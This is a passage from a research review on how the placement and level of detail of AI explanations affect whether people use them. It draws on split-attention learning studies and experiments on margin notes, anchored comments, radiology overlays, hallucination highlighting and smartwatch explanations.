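| Chart in the same order as the table | 15 | About 19 |
| Chart whose bars light up the matching rows | 15 | 8 |
| Coloured rows, no chart | 0 | 8 |

These counts overstate the work for an adviser who has memorised the table or checks only the top two bars. Still, most of the saving comes from removing the search, and a designer can do that by linking the bars to the rows without moving the chart. Colouring the rows also removes the trips back and forth, but eight shades scattered over a table are harder to compare than eight bars with a common baseline, where the most important input is visible at a glance.

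An experiment on narrated slides supports the idea that reducing search helps even when nothing moves closer together. *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* tested a system that zooms in on the part of a slide being discussed and highlights the item the narrator mentions. The 24 participants reported less cognitive load and scored higher on comprehension than with static slides and the same narration. The system always combined zooming with highlighting, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

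### How large is the benefit for learning?

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find a moderate benefit from placing related text and pictures together. Ginns's 2006 meta-analysis found an average benefit of 0.72 standard deviations (a measure of how widely test scores vary), according to *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2019), a research summary for teachers. *Text-Picture Integration in Multimedia Learning* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2016) separated tests of memory from tests of transfer, which require learners to apply what they have learned. The largest of the three meta-analyses, *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018), covers 2,426 learners.

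| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Comparisons | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginns | Learning | 37 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues | Memory | 45 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | Transfer | 43 | 0.39 |
| Cenkci and Schroeder | Learning | 58 | 0.63 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a benefit of 0.63 means that the average learner with integrated material outscored about 74% of learners with separated material.

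The benefit is probably smaller on the screens where AI explanations appear. In Clearing House Unterricht's breakdown of the 2018 results, it was 0.80 for worksheets, 0.50 for computer-based material and 0.24 for interactive pictures, although only five comparisons tested interactive pictures. Wang and colleagues also found larger benefits on paper than on screens.

The benefit also depends on the material. Ginns found a benefit of 0.78 for complex material, where learners must consider many parts together, and a statistically non-significant 0.28 for simple material. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the benefit was 0.74 when text and picture contained different information, and 0.26 when the picture made sense without the text. The 0.26 comes from four comparisons and was not statistically significant.

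So a designer should check whether users need to combine the explanation with other information. An adviser who sees a bar labelled "tuition" has to check the table to find out whether the student has paid. Labelling the bar "tuition: unpaid" may give her all she needs, in which case its distance from the table matters much less.

Older results may also make design principles look stronger than they are. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* covers 181 studies. The average benefit was an effect size of 0.37, and it declined slightly with each year of publication. This average combines many principles, so it doesn't estimate the effect of placement alone.

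**Researchers know more about whether integration helps than about why.** If Chandler and Sweller's explanation is right, people should experience less load with integrated material. Wang and colleagues found a small reduction of 0.24 in reported load, based on only 11 comparisons. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) systematically reviewed the evidence in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*. According to the summary of that review in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (Zhang, de Koning and Paas, 2024), most studies that measured load could not confirm the expected difference. Load questionnaires may be too crude to detect the difference, or integration may work another way, such as by prompting people to make connections they would not otherwise attempt.

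Three experiments in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (2019) tested the effect of distance. When participants had to combine two pictures, a greater distance between the pictures left them with less capacity for a second memory task but did not slow them down. When they had to combine a picture and a text, distance slowed them down but did not affect the second task. In the third experiment, which used realistic learning materials, participants looked back and forth between text and picture less often when the two were apart, but they learned just as much.

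This third result is relevant to AI explanations because it concerns what people do with the material as well as what they remember. Even people with a learning task made fewer connections between items that were separated, but increasing the distance further did not reduce those connections any more. If that holds for AI interfaces, attaching an explanation to its item will matter more than moving a side panel a few centimetres closer.

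Learners can also overcome separation by matching the text to the diagram themselves. Clearing House Unterricht describes a 2015 experiment by Tindall-Ford and colleagues, in which 48 seventh-graders studied geometry. One group saw the text apart from the diagram, one saw it in place, and one dragged each piece of text to the right spot on the screen. The last two groups performed about equally well, and both did much better than the first. However, pupils in a maths lesson have time to drag text into place, and a busy adviser may not.

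### Is the explanation worth the effort?

People may also skip an explanation because they expect too little from it. In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed studies of how people use explanations, mostly in knowledge-based systems, which draw on stored expert knowledge. They concluded that people don't use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. Explanations matter most when users notice an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a specific piece of knowledge they need to solve the problem.

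They recommended making explanations specific to the user's situation and either showing them automatically, if this is relatively unobtrusive, or offering them through links. Their conclusions fit newer evidence. In the dropout experiment, for example, people took longer to decide when the AI disagreed with them. An unexpected prediction is an anomaly, which gives people a reason to look for an explanation.

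We can write the condition for reading an explanation as an inequality:

**p × G > F + R + M**

Here p is the chance that the explanation changes the decision, and G is the average gain when it does. F, R and M are the effort it takes to find the explanation, read it and match it to the data. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a similar cost-benefit account in experiments.

Suppose a changed decision saves the adviser ten minutes of later work on average, so G is 600 seconds. When the AI agrees with her, an explanation will rarely change her mind, so let p be 1%. Reading the explanation is then worth 6 seconds of her time. When the AI disagrees, let p be 10%, which makes reading the explanation worth 60 seconds. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

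| Explanation | Finding | Reading | Matching | Total cost | Worth it if the AI agrees? | Worth it if the AI disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rows | 0 s | 4 s | 0 s | 4 s | Yes | Yes |
| Bar chart in a side panel | 2 s | 8 s | 17 s | 27 s | No | Yes |
| 270-word text below the table | 2 s | 68 s | 20 s | 90 s | No | No |

The matching time for the chart is based on an assumed 84 rows at a fifth of a second each. The reading time for the text is based on an assumed speed of 240 words a minute.

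Better placement would make little difference to the text in this example. Even if a designer removed the entire cost of finding and matching it, 68 seconds of reading would remain, which is more than it is worth. The designer would have to shorten it. For the chart, matching is the largest cost. Linking each bar to its row would cut the total from 27 seconds to 10, so the chart would be worth reading whenever p is above 1.7%, instead of 4.5%. An adviser who puts the chance below 1.7% will skip the chart in either layout, and one who puts it above 4.5% will read it in both. **Placement only changes the behaviour of people between these two thresholds.**

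The example also uses the same benefit for every format, which is a simplification. Coloured rows give no reasons, so they may be less likely than a written explanation to change a decision. An explanation can also change a decision for the worse, which lowers G.

People guess, rather than calculate, whether an explanation will be useful before they read it, and they probably base the guess on earlier ones. An adviser who has opened ten charts and learned nothing new may ignore the eleventh, even if it reveals a serious error. Her decision also depends on the benefit she sees in reading. If she misses a struggling student, most of the harm falls on the student, so she may read less than the university would want.

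### Do people want to know?

The inequality assumes that people want explanations only to make better decisions. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) argues that two other motives matter. It draws on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's 2020 theory that people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. Each expectation can be positive, neutral or negative. People seek information when they expect something good from it, ignore it when they expect nothing, and may avoid it when they expect something bad.

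An adviser might avoid an explanation because she fears it will show that she overlooked something. Moving the explanation into the table would make it harder to avoid, but it would not make her want to know what it says. Another adviser might study an explanation out of curiosity about how the system works, even if it cannot affect today's decision.

Beretta and Rinzivillo add that people misjudge these benefits. Someone who trusts the system too much sees no point in checking its reasons, and someone who has used it for weeks may wrongly believe they already know how it works. But people can also read too much. A user might keep asking why a forecast is bad, believing that understanding it will let them change an outcome that is beyond their control.

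This is a position paper with no new data. Its framework includes three motives and biases that push in both directions, so it can account for almost any behaviour after the fact. It would be more useful if researchers asked people what they expected from an explanation before showing it, then checked whether the answers predicted who read it.

Even so, if users skip explanations because they expect to learn nothing, designers could make it clearer when an explanation contains something unusual. For instance, the system could flag a prediction that depends heavily on a single input. Users would then expect to gain more from reading the explanation. Unlike integration, this would not require changing the layout.

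### When integration can backfire

Chandler and Sweller found limits to integration in the same 1991 series. In their second experiment, each source of information made sense on its own, and integrated instructions were no better than separated ones. In the next three, adding seemingly useful but unnecessary text, such as a commentary on a diagram, could make learning worse, even when the text was integrated. This redundancy effect occurs because people spend effort reading the extra material and relating it to what they have already understood.

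Suppose a row in the adviser's table shows "Tuition paid: no", and a note inside the row reads "This student has not paid tuition". The note is fully integrated but adds no information. It would also be harder to ignore there than in a side panel, so it is best to delete it.

Whether an explanation is redundant depends on how much the reader already knows. Slava Kalyuga, working with Chandler and Sweller, found that beginners learn better when text is integrated with a diagram, while more experienced learners do better with the diagram alone. This is an example of the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or harmful as they gain knowledge. In a related experiment, beginners at first did better with a diagram and spoken text than with the diagram alone. This advantage disappeared after two training sessions and reversed after a third.

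Unlike these materials, AI explanations include information about the particular case that expertise can't replace. An experienced adviser already knows that unpaid tuition is a warning sign, so a general sentence about it is redundant, but she still needs to be told how much it counted towards the prediction for this particular student. Her expertise may help her take that in from a colour or a number instead of a paragraph. This suggests integrating the part that changes from case to case and letting experienced users hide the rest.

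Clutter is another limit. In 1995, Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell published the proximity compatibility principle, a guideline for arranging displays such as cockpit instruments. Under this principle, information should be close together if people have to combine it for a task, and more separate if they have to focus on one item. Closeness here includes shared colours and connecting lines as well as physical distance.

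The best place for an explanation therefore depends on the user's question. If the adviser wants to know whether the system used the right tuition record, the importance of tuition belongs in the tuition row. If she wants to know which of eight inputs mattered most, the eight importances belong side by side in a chart. A single layout may not work well for both questions.

Head-up displays show the trade-off in aviation. They project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who can read it without looking down at the instruments, but the symbols overlap with the view outside. In a simulator study that Wickens and Jeffrey Long published in 1995, pilots controlled their flight path better with a head-up display but took longer to notice an aircraft that unexpectedly blocked the runway.

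Red and green highlights on a data table could similarly draw the adviser's attention away from an uncoloured row that had little weight in the model, such as a recent change of address. If the model's output is wrong, that row may be where she should look. The comparison with pilots is loose, because a data table stays still and an adviser has more time.

Packing information tightly can also make each item harder to find. In their earlier studies, Zhang and colleagues found that integration helped students who learned from a large sheet of paper, but not those who used an ordinary A4 sheet. They suspected that on a small page, the effort of picking out one item among many close neighbours might cancel the benefit of having the text next to the picture.

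One experiment tested whether density cancels the benefit of placing text close to a diagram. It gave 146 university students 12 minutes to study a diagram and text about the kidney on a computer screen. The text was either integrated into the diagram or separated from it, and the material was either about 50 or 33 centimetres wide. Neither the layout nor the size had a significant effect on memory, comprehension or reported load. The four groups averaged between 9.2 and 10.4 correct answers on a 24-question comprehension test, where guessing would give about 6. The material was therefore hard for everyone, which may have hidden a difference between the layouts. The two sizes may also have been too similar. The idea remains plausible, but this experiment does not support it.

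### Students have to study, but users can leave

In the kidney experiment, the students sat in a laboratory for a fixed time, could not zoom in or use the mouse, and knew that a test would follow. The three best performers won up to 50 euros. In other studies of split attention, people also usually have a reason to study the material, and researchers measure what they learned. An adviser, by contrast, wants to make a decision and move on to the next student.

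This difference could make placement matter more for AI explanations than for learning materials. A student who finds a layout tiring may work harder and score just as well, so the test shows no effect. An adviser who finds it equally tiring can stop reading. A layout that takes slightly more effort to read could therefore lead people to skip the explanation, even if the same layout had no visible effect on learning.

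But placement could also matter less. If the adviser sees no need for an explanation, she won't try to match it to the table, so the distance between them makes no difference. Users also see the same screen many times, unlike most participants in learning experiments. After a few weeks, an adviser no longer has to search for the tuition row.

Time pressure adds to the uncertainty. On transfer tests, Wang and colleagues found that closeness helped more when the system controlled the pace (0.52) and when learning time was short (0.55). Advisers control their own pace, which suggests a smaller benefit, but they often have little time, which suggests a larger one.

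Better learning does not guarantee better decisions, since people can understand and remember an explanation of a wrong prediction. We can therefore learn more about placement from experiments that move the same AI explanation around the screen, such as Mao's, than from another study of diagrams and text.

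## What changes when the same explanation is moved closer to what it explains?

Closer explanations take less effort to reach, and people often prefer them. There is less evidence that they improve decisions. A 1995 experiment found an improvement, but two recent experiments found no reliable change in understanding or speed.

Few studies isolate the effect of placement, because most comparisons of layouts also change the content. In the dropout experiment, for instance, the text included reasons that the coloured rows did not. The three experiments that come closest kept the content the same, or nearly the same, and changed where it appeared or what it was linked to. Only the oldest used explanations of a system's advice. Of the other two, one used a chatbot's answers about a document and the other used readers' comments on articles.

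### Links from an expert system's advice

*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) compared two versions of an expert system that gave advice on company finances. Both versions contained the same information, but one offered its explanations through hypertext links and the other as conventional text.

These were "deep" explanations, which supply the background knowledge behind the advice. For example, a reader who doesn't know how analysts measure liquidity can't judge a warning that a company's liquidity is poor. *Use of hypertext to provide explanations in knowledge-based systems* (Mao, Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1994) had already described a simulated system, Hyper-FINALYZER, with links from the advice to this background knowledge and links between related concepts and procedures. In such a system, a reader could go from the word "liquidity"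 to a definition, and from there to the ratio that measures it. *Enhancing explanations in knowledge-based systems with hypertext* (Mao, Benbasat and Dhaliwal, 1996) argued that links from the output would make explanations more relevant, because people would learn about a concept in the context where it came up.

In the 1995 experiment, 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students thought aloud as they worked on a realistic financial analysis problem. The computer logged which explanations they requested and when. Both groups requested significantly more deep explanations when these were linked. People with the linked version also improved their decision accuracy significantly more.

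The timing of the requests changed too. In the linked version, people made about 37% of their requests for deep explanations while they were forming a judgement, rather than while reading about a concept in the abstract. This is the best available sign that links can lead people to consult explanations while deciding, though they still made most of their requests at other times. Mao and Izak Benbasat returned to the experiment in a 2001 article on contextualized access to knowledge, meaning access from the place where the user needs it.

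Of the three experiments, only this one followed people from opening an explanation to making a decision. The think-aloud records also fit the result. Deep explanations helped people understand the advice, especially when it involved unfamiliar concepts.

But the gain in accuracy could have several causes. People may have requested more explanations simply because links let them reach one in fewer steps. A shortcut key or a good search box might have had the same effect without attaching anything to the advice. In terms of the earlier inequality, links lower both the effort of finding an explanation (F) and the effort of matching it to the advice (M), and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

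People with links also read a different mix of explanations, although both systems contained the same information. "How" explanations, which describe how to reach a result, made up 42% of their deep requests, compared with 28% in the other group. The better decisions could have come from reading more, from reading more about procedures, or from reading at the right moment.

Clickable text was still new to many people in 1995, so novelty may have encouraged participants to click. The explanations also taught general financial knowledge rather than showing how a model had weighed the data in a particular case. Professionals using the financial system asked for a much higher percentage of "how" explanations than students, who asked more often about reasons and overall strategy.

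### Notes anchored to a passage, or answers in a chat panel

In *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) ran a similar comparison with a language model that answers questions about a text. Each participant read two non-fiction documents of about 500 words each. For one, they typed questions into a chat panel to the right of the document. For the other, they selected a passage and typed a question into a comment box attached to it, where the answer appeared. Clicking on the box highlighted its passage.

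Both versions used the same model and put its answers to the right of the document, so the experiment mainly tests anchoring. It does not compare answers inside the text with answers outside it. The content of the answers was only roughly the same in both versions because participants wrote their own questions.

Joshi and Vogel recruited 29 people online and excluded three who had used other study aids, leaving 26. Two hours after reading, they answered six multiple-choice questions about each document from memory, with 60 seconds per test. The two versions did not differ significantly in test scores, reading time, workload or how often people said they would use them. Still, 17 of the 26 participants (65%) ranked the margin notes first. Twelve said the notes were easier or more intuitive, and one was glad to avoid "having to move to a separate chat".

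Anchoring questions to a passage did change how people asked them. In the margin notes, 37% of questions used words such as "this" or "it" to refer to something in the document. In the chat panel, only 22% used such words, and most of those referred to the participant's own earlier messages. One person reading about wagon wheels in the chat version asked, "what were wagon wheels made of before iron?" Another, using the margin notes, selected the relevant passage and asked, "how much of an impact did this have for the world?"

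An anchor can save effort before an explanation exists, as well as after. An adviser who can click on the tuition row and type "why does this matter?" doesn't have to describe the row first, so she might ask questions she otherwise wouldn't have bothered to phrase. This experiment could not test this, because everyone had to obtain exactly three answers per document in both versions. The rule made the comparison fairer, but it also kept the experiment from measuring whether people use the explanation at all, which is the behaviour placement seems most likely to affect.

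The equal test scores are weak evidence for other reasons too. Participants took the test without the document or the notes, so they could not benefit from one advantage they had mentioned, finding an earlier answer quickly. The questions covered the document rather than the AI's answers, so someone could do well after ignoring every answer. The sample was also small, with 26 people. If a person's two scores are moderately correlated (0.5), a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.57 standard deviations. The average benefit of integration for computer-based learning material was 0.50, so Joshi and Vogel could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

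In their third experiment, Joshi and Vogel kept the notes in the margin and varied who wrote them, from summaries generated entirely by the AI to notes people wrote without AI. The median rating of mental demand was 11.5 out of 100 for the AI summaries and 61 for the unaided notes, but comprehension did not differ significantly between the six kinds of notes among 32 participants. They also tried a 24-hour delay and harder documents with a more detailed test, and again found no significant differences. If writing the notes oneself makes no measurable difference to comprehension, moving them a few centimetres probably won't either.

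#### Who chooses the anchor?

In the margin-notes experiment, people picked the passages themselves, but AI systems usually determine where an explanation goes, such as which rows of the adviser's table turn red. In Joshi and Vogel's second experiment, thirty people got three summaries of parts of a document, either by selecting the passages themselves or by pressing a button that let the AI select them.

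Selecting passages took longer, with a median reading time of 3.4 minutes compared with 2.8. People also rated it as more effort (a median of 35 out of 100, compared with 14), but 23 of the 30 ranked it first. Several said it made them read the document. Test scores did not differ significantly.

The AI tended to put its notes near the beginning of the document, while people spread theirs more evenly. An anchored note draws attention to its passage whether or not the passage deserves it, so a poor choice of anchor could do more harm than a poorly placed side panel. The experiment did not measure this harm, and it changed the notes' content along with their anchors, because a different passage produces a different summary.

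### Comments after the article, or next to the sentence

The most detailed comparison of positions uses comments written from a reader's point of view. Chen, Han and Zhong (2025), in *Embedding User Comments into Long-Form Reading*, gave 24 undergraduates four long articles from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each article came with ten comments, which the researchers had drafted with the help of a language model and tied to particular sentences. Every participant read one article in each of four layouts:

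- **After the article:** all comments appeared in a list at the end.
- **After the sentence:** each comment directly followed the sentence it was about.
- **Between the lines:** each comment appeared in a separate block, and longer ones opened with a click.
- **On click:** markers showed which sentences had comments, and selecting one opened the comments in a side panel.

Each article had the same comments, attached to the same sentences, and the same test questions in every layout. Different participants saw an article in different layouts, which balanced articles and layouts across the group.

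| Layout | Scroll events during first reading | Ease of finding and reading comments (1 to 7) | Viewpoints correctly recognised | Average total time | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the article | 36.5 | 3.5 | 40 of 48 | 374 s | 6 |
| After the sentence | 8.1 | 5.6 | 41 of 48 | 356 s | 7 |
| Between the lines | 6.6 | 4.9 | 43 of 48 | 363 s | 4 |
| On click | 8.3 | 4.5 | 38 of 48 | 348 s | 7 |

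Participants scrolled much less when comments were available at the sentence than when they were listed at the end. With the list at the end, they scrolled about two page lengths in total, which fits the idea that they went to the comments and back. In the other layouts, they scrolled 0.4 to 0.6 page lengths. Depending on the layout, 21 to 23 of the 24 participants scrolled less than they did with the list.

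This result is partly built into the design, since readers have to go to the bottom of the page to read a comment placed there. The ratings are more informative. Participants found comments significantly easier to find and read when they appeared after the sentence or between the lines than after the article. The layout with clickable markers did not have a clear advantage on this rating. It also scored higher on physical demand than the list at the end, despite requiring much less scrolling. Participants opened comments an average of 6.5 times during their first reading, and each opening took a click.

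Less scrolling did not make people reliably faster. The differences in total time were small compared with the variation between people, and scrolling probably took up little of the roughly six-minute task, most of which went into reading, thinking and answering.

The accuracy results are weak evidence either way. For each layout, participants gave at least 45 correct answers out of 48 on the article and at least 46 out of 48 on how comments related to it, because they could look back at the text while answering. They answered the questions about whether a viewpoint had appeared in the comments from memory, so those were harder. Guessing on them would give about 24 correct answers out of 48, and the best and worst layouts differed by only five.

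Participants also had a reason to look for the comments wherever these were placed, because they knew after the first article that questions about them would follow. As in the learning studies, this could hide an effect of distance on people who are free to skip the comments.

#### Why preferences split

No layout was a clear favorite, and people who preferred the same layout often gave similar reasons. Those who preferred comments after the sentence liked being able to compare a comment with the text immediately. Those who preferred separate blocks liked having comments nearby but visually distinct from the article. One supporter of the clickable markers liked opening and closing comments at will. Two people who preferred the list at the end wanted to finish the article before reading others' opinions of it.

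In 19 of 24 cases, counting ties, participants' top-ranked layout was the one they had rated highest for uninterrupted reading. It had the fewest scroll events in only four cases. A designer who counts scrolls or clicks would therefore learn little about which layout people want.

The objection to seeing comments too early also applies to AI explanations. A red tuition row could sway an adviser who has not yet looked at the student's grades. The comparison is otherwise loose, because comments offer opinions about an article that makes sense without them, while an explanation may be the only way to check a prediction.

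### Earlier experiments with notes in place

The idea of opening a note at the spot it refers to goes back to the 1990s. In *Fluid Documents*, Chang, Mackinlay and Zellweger (1999) observed that links allow notes of almost any length but separate them from their context on the page. Their system at the Xerox PARC research centre used animation to make room for a note on the page.

*The impact of fluid documents on reading and browsing* (Zellweger, Regli and colleagues, 2000) reports an observational study of people using fluid documents. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, it compared notes that opened between the lines, over the text or in the margin with footnotes and pop-up windows. People kept notes open for less time when the notes appeared near the words they explained, and preferences varied.

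A shorter opening time could mean that readers didn't have to find their place again, or that they read the note less carefully. Without a comprehension test, we can't tell which.

A later system called TaggedComments let people pin comments to the relevant step of a software tutorial. Chen and colleagues report that its users found helpful comments more easily and preferred it to an ordinary comment section, although some complained of visual complexity. Their performance on the tutorial task did not differ significantly. The comment-placement study also found easier access without a measurable gain in performance. TaggedComments also let people sort comments into categories, so its advantages may not come from placement.

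### Marks on a medical scan, or words beside it

Radiology seems well suited to testing placement because an AI system can mark a suspicious spot on the scan or describe it in words. But most of the available experiments change the information in the explanation as well as its placement.

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, asked ten radiologists to look for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest x-rays, both without AI and with three versions of an AI's output. They measured performance with the area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of healthy and diseased cases.

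| Version | Area under the curve | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | Significantly better |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | No significant difference |
| Text, confidence score and overlay on the scan | 0.80 | No significant difference |

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the version with the overlay, although they performed best with text alone. This doesn't show that explanations work better beside a scan than on top of it, because the overlay version kept the text and score and also showed where the finding was. Performance was already lower with text and a score than with text alone. If something in the richer versions reduced performance, the score is as likely a cause as the overlay.

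Tang and colleagues also allowed only 25 seconds per x-ray, which may have been too short for radiologists to use the more complex versions. A real test of placement would compare the words "upper left lung" beside the x-ray with a mark at the same location on the x-ray.

Other experiments with chest x-rays have similar limits. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 x-rays on four occasions, with made-up AI results on three of them. Only some conditions included a box on the scan, but a box also adds information about location. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* deals with heat maps and outlines, which both appear on the scan, so it concerns form rather than placement. Researchers have also compared marks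 that are always visible with marks that appear when a radiologist queries a spot, but this changes visibility rather than placement.

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest x-rays with and without boxes drawn on them that supposedly came from an AI. With a correct box, the radiologists looked at the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner than without one and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looked at more of the lungs.

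So the boxes did not narrow the radiologists' search, although people often worry that highlighting will. In the mammogram study led by Gommers, however, radiologists looked at less of the breast when they had AI support. The x-ray result is preliminary because the study had only three participants, who all read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. All three made more errors on 12 healthy x-rays when these had a misplaced box than when they had none. One judged only two of the 12 correctly with the box, compared with seven without it.

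### Saliency maps over an image, or next to it

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. A designer can lay the map over the image or show it alongside. With an overlay, users don't have to match two pictures, but the colours can hide details underneath.

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists integrated and side-by-side presentation as solutions to the same problem. One example lays a saliency map over chest CT scans, and another puts the patient's values next to bars that show their importance. The paper suggests letting users hide the explanation because it can become intertwined with the data. This is sensible advice for an overlay, but it is based on design experience, not a comparison of the two layouts.

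Evidence from saliency maps on how much presentation matters is suggestive but mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance on a task but often had no effect or made it worse. The nature of the task mattered more than the choice of explanation method, including how it was visualised, which had surprisingly little impact.

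Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, did find an effect of presentation, but on a different outcome. They asked people whether the area highlighted by a saliency map matched an object in the picture, and the answers depended on whether the map was drawn as a plain mask, contour lines or a heat map. People were also more willing to accept a map that spilled over the edges of an object than one that covered only part of it.

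These two results are compatible because a map's design can change what people see in it without changing how well they do their work. The map's location might have the same limited effect. Zhao and colleagues note that most studies keep the presentation of explanations fixed, and their own experiment varied the map's design but not its location. To learn whether overlays work better than adjacent maps, researchers would have to show the same map in both positions and measure performance on a real task.

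### Why did only the oldest experiment find better decisions?

Mao's participants could decide how many explanations to open, so the links could change their behaviour. Joshi and Vogel fixed the number of answers, and Chen and colleagues asked questions that drew people to the comments in every layout. Placement can hardly improve decisions by getting people to read more if everyone has to read about the same amount.

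The explanations in the 1995 experiment also gave some participants knowledge they lacked and needed for the task. By contrast, people can understand a short document for general readers without a chatbot, or an article without its comments. This difference fits the finding from learning research that integration helps most when people have to combine two sources to understand either.

The separate version may also have been harder to use in 1995 than it would be now. Users can glance at a modern side panel without clicking, so linking its contents to the output would save less effort than Mao's links did and would probably have a smaller effect on decisions.

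All three accounts are guesses, because the experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and measures. The 1995 result could be partly luck, as it comes from 55 people working on one problem. Neither of the two newer experiments measured decisions about an AI's advice, so they don't count as failed replications.

| Study | What moved | Sample | Access | Understanding | Decisions | Preference |
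|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | Explanations linked from the advice, or in conventional text | 26 professionals and 29 students | More requests, 37% of them made while judging | Deep explanations made advice clearer, according to think-aloud records | More accurate | Shift towards "how" explanations |
| Joshi and Vogel, first experiment | AI answers anchored to a passage, or in a chat panel | 26 adults | Number of answers fixed, but questions could point to the text | No significant difference | Not tested | 65% ranked anchored notes first |
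| Chen and colleagues | Comments at the sentence, or after the article | 24 students | Far less scrolling, and two of three local layouts rated easier to use | No significant difference, with most scores near the maximum | Not tested | Split across all four layouts |
| Zellweger and colleagues | Notes opened near their anchor, or as footnotes and pop-ups | Readers in an observational study | Nearby notes stayed open for less time | Not tested | Not tested | Varied |

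## How much detail can an explanation carry before people stop using it?

No study has found a fixed limit. People often rate richer explanations as more useful even when their performance doesn't improve, but a very brief explanation can leave out what they need. The studies are hard to compare because "overload" can mean that an explanation is too long, contains too many items, clutters the screen or uses an unfamiliar format. Most experiments changed more than one of these at once.

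### Highlights in the answer, explanations below it

In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested how much help people need to spot errors in an AI system's answers. The answers were about a fictional company's internal documents, and the researchers planted errors in nearly two thirds of the answers. Some sentences contradicted the documents, and others made claims the documents didn't support.

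Twelve people each worked through 80 answers, for 960 trials in total. They had up to five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions, and they could click a button to open the documents. GPT-5 labeled every sentence as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and 96.5% of its labels were correct. Each person used four displays, and the three with highlights all used these labels.

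| Display | What it adds | Correct quiz answers | Times people opened the documents, per 20 answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | | 78.1% | 9.33 | 153 s |
| One colour | Marks suspicious sentences | 84.4% | 10.83 | 153 s |
| Two colours | Separates contradicted from unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 12.25 | 162 s |
| Two colours with explanations | Gives reasons in a block of text below the answer | 86.9% | 9.08 | 166 s |

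The times exclude trials in which people hit the five-minute limit. People did clearly better with all three highlighted displays than with the plain answer. Neither adding the second colour nor adding the explanations made a statistically clear difference compared with the previous display.

The last comparison does not rule out that explanations helped or hurt accuracy by several percentage points. The odds of a correct answer with explanations were 0.97 times the odds without them, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.47. From a baseline of 87.5% correct, that interval corresponds to accuracy between about 82% and 91%.

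When participants ranked the four displays by usefulness at the end, they tended to rank the richer ones higher. Kamei and colleagues call the mismatch with the quiz results a performance-perception gap. The rankings don't show how much more useful people found the explanations, because ties weren't allowed.

People may also have valued something the quiz did not measure. Some wrote that the explanations saved effort or served as excerpts from the documents. Participants opened the documents about a quarter less often with explanations than with two colours alone, although the evidence for this drop is weak. If they read the explanation instead of the source, that was reasonable with such an accurate error detector but would be riskier with a poor one. In a follow-up test of the two-colour display, people answered 78.6% of questions correctly when the labels were deliberately wrong and 90.0%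 when they were not. But the two cases used different answers, so harder questions may explain some of the gap.

The experiment changed placement as well as detail. The highlights were inside the answer, but the explanations were below it, so readers had to match each reason to its sentence. To help them, the explanations repeated every flagged sentence. In the English version of one example, the answer is about 120 words long and the explanations are about 170. Roughly 40% of the explanatory text repeats the flagged sentences or evidence it has already quoted. A short reason attached to each highlight would avoid most of this repetition, but Kamei and colleagues did not test this.

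### Icons instead of sentences on a small screen

Long explanations are a bigger problem on a smartwatch, where a few sentences may not fit. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, simulated a watch on a desktop screen. Their 44 participants watched 30-second videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and imagined that they were doing the activity. An AI then suggested an action, such as opening an app, and they accepted or dismissed it. Everyone tried four versions, with ten videos each:

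- **No explanation:** the watch showed only the suggestion.
- **Text:** a few sentences explained the suggestion, and people could scroll to read the rest.
- **Structured:** four icons with short labels gave the user's goal, activity, location and the object they were using.
- **Adaptive:** the same four items appeared automatically when the AI was unsure, and otherwise stayed hidden until the user tapped a button.

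The text and structured explanations took up the same amount of screen space, so the comparison mostly concerns length and format.

| Version | Extra time before responding, compared with no explanation | Acceptance of suggestions, compared with no explanation | Effort of reading, compared with text (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.6 s | About the same | |
| Structured | 1.9 s | 7 percentage points higher | 0.8 lower |
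| Adaptive | 2.7 s | About the same | 0.6 lower |

The short version was quicker and easier to read, and people felt they understood the AI about equally well with all three kinds of explanation. But they were somewhat less satisfied with the structured explanations than with the text. The difference was statistically significant for the adaptive version and narrowly missed significance for the always-visible one.

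The interviews help explain this. Thirty people complained that there was too much text, yet 31 found it easy to understand, often because it sounded like a person talking. At least 17 people therefore said both. The icons were short but unfamiliar. Twenty-three people had trouble understanding them or how they fitted together, and one had to keep reminding themselves what they meant.

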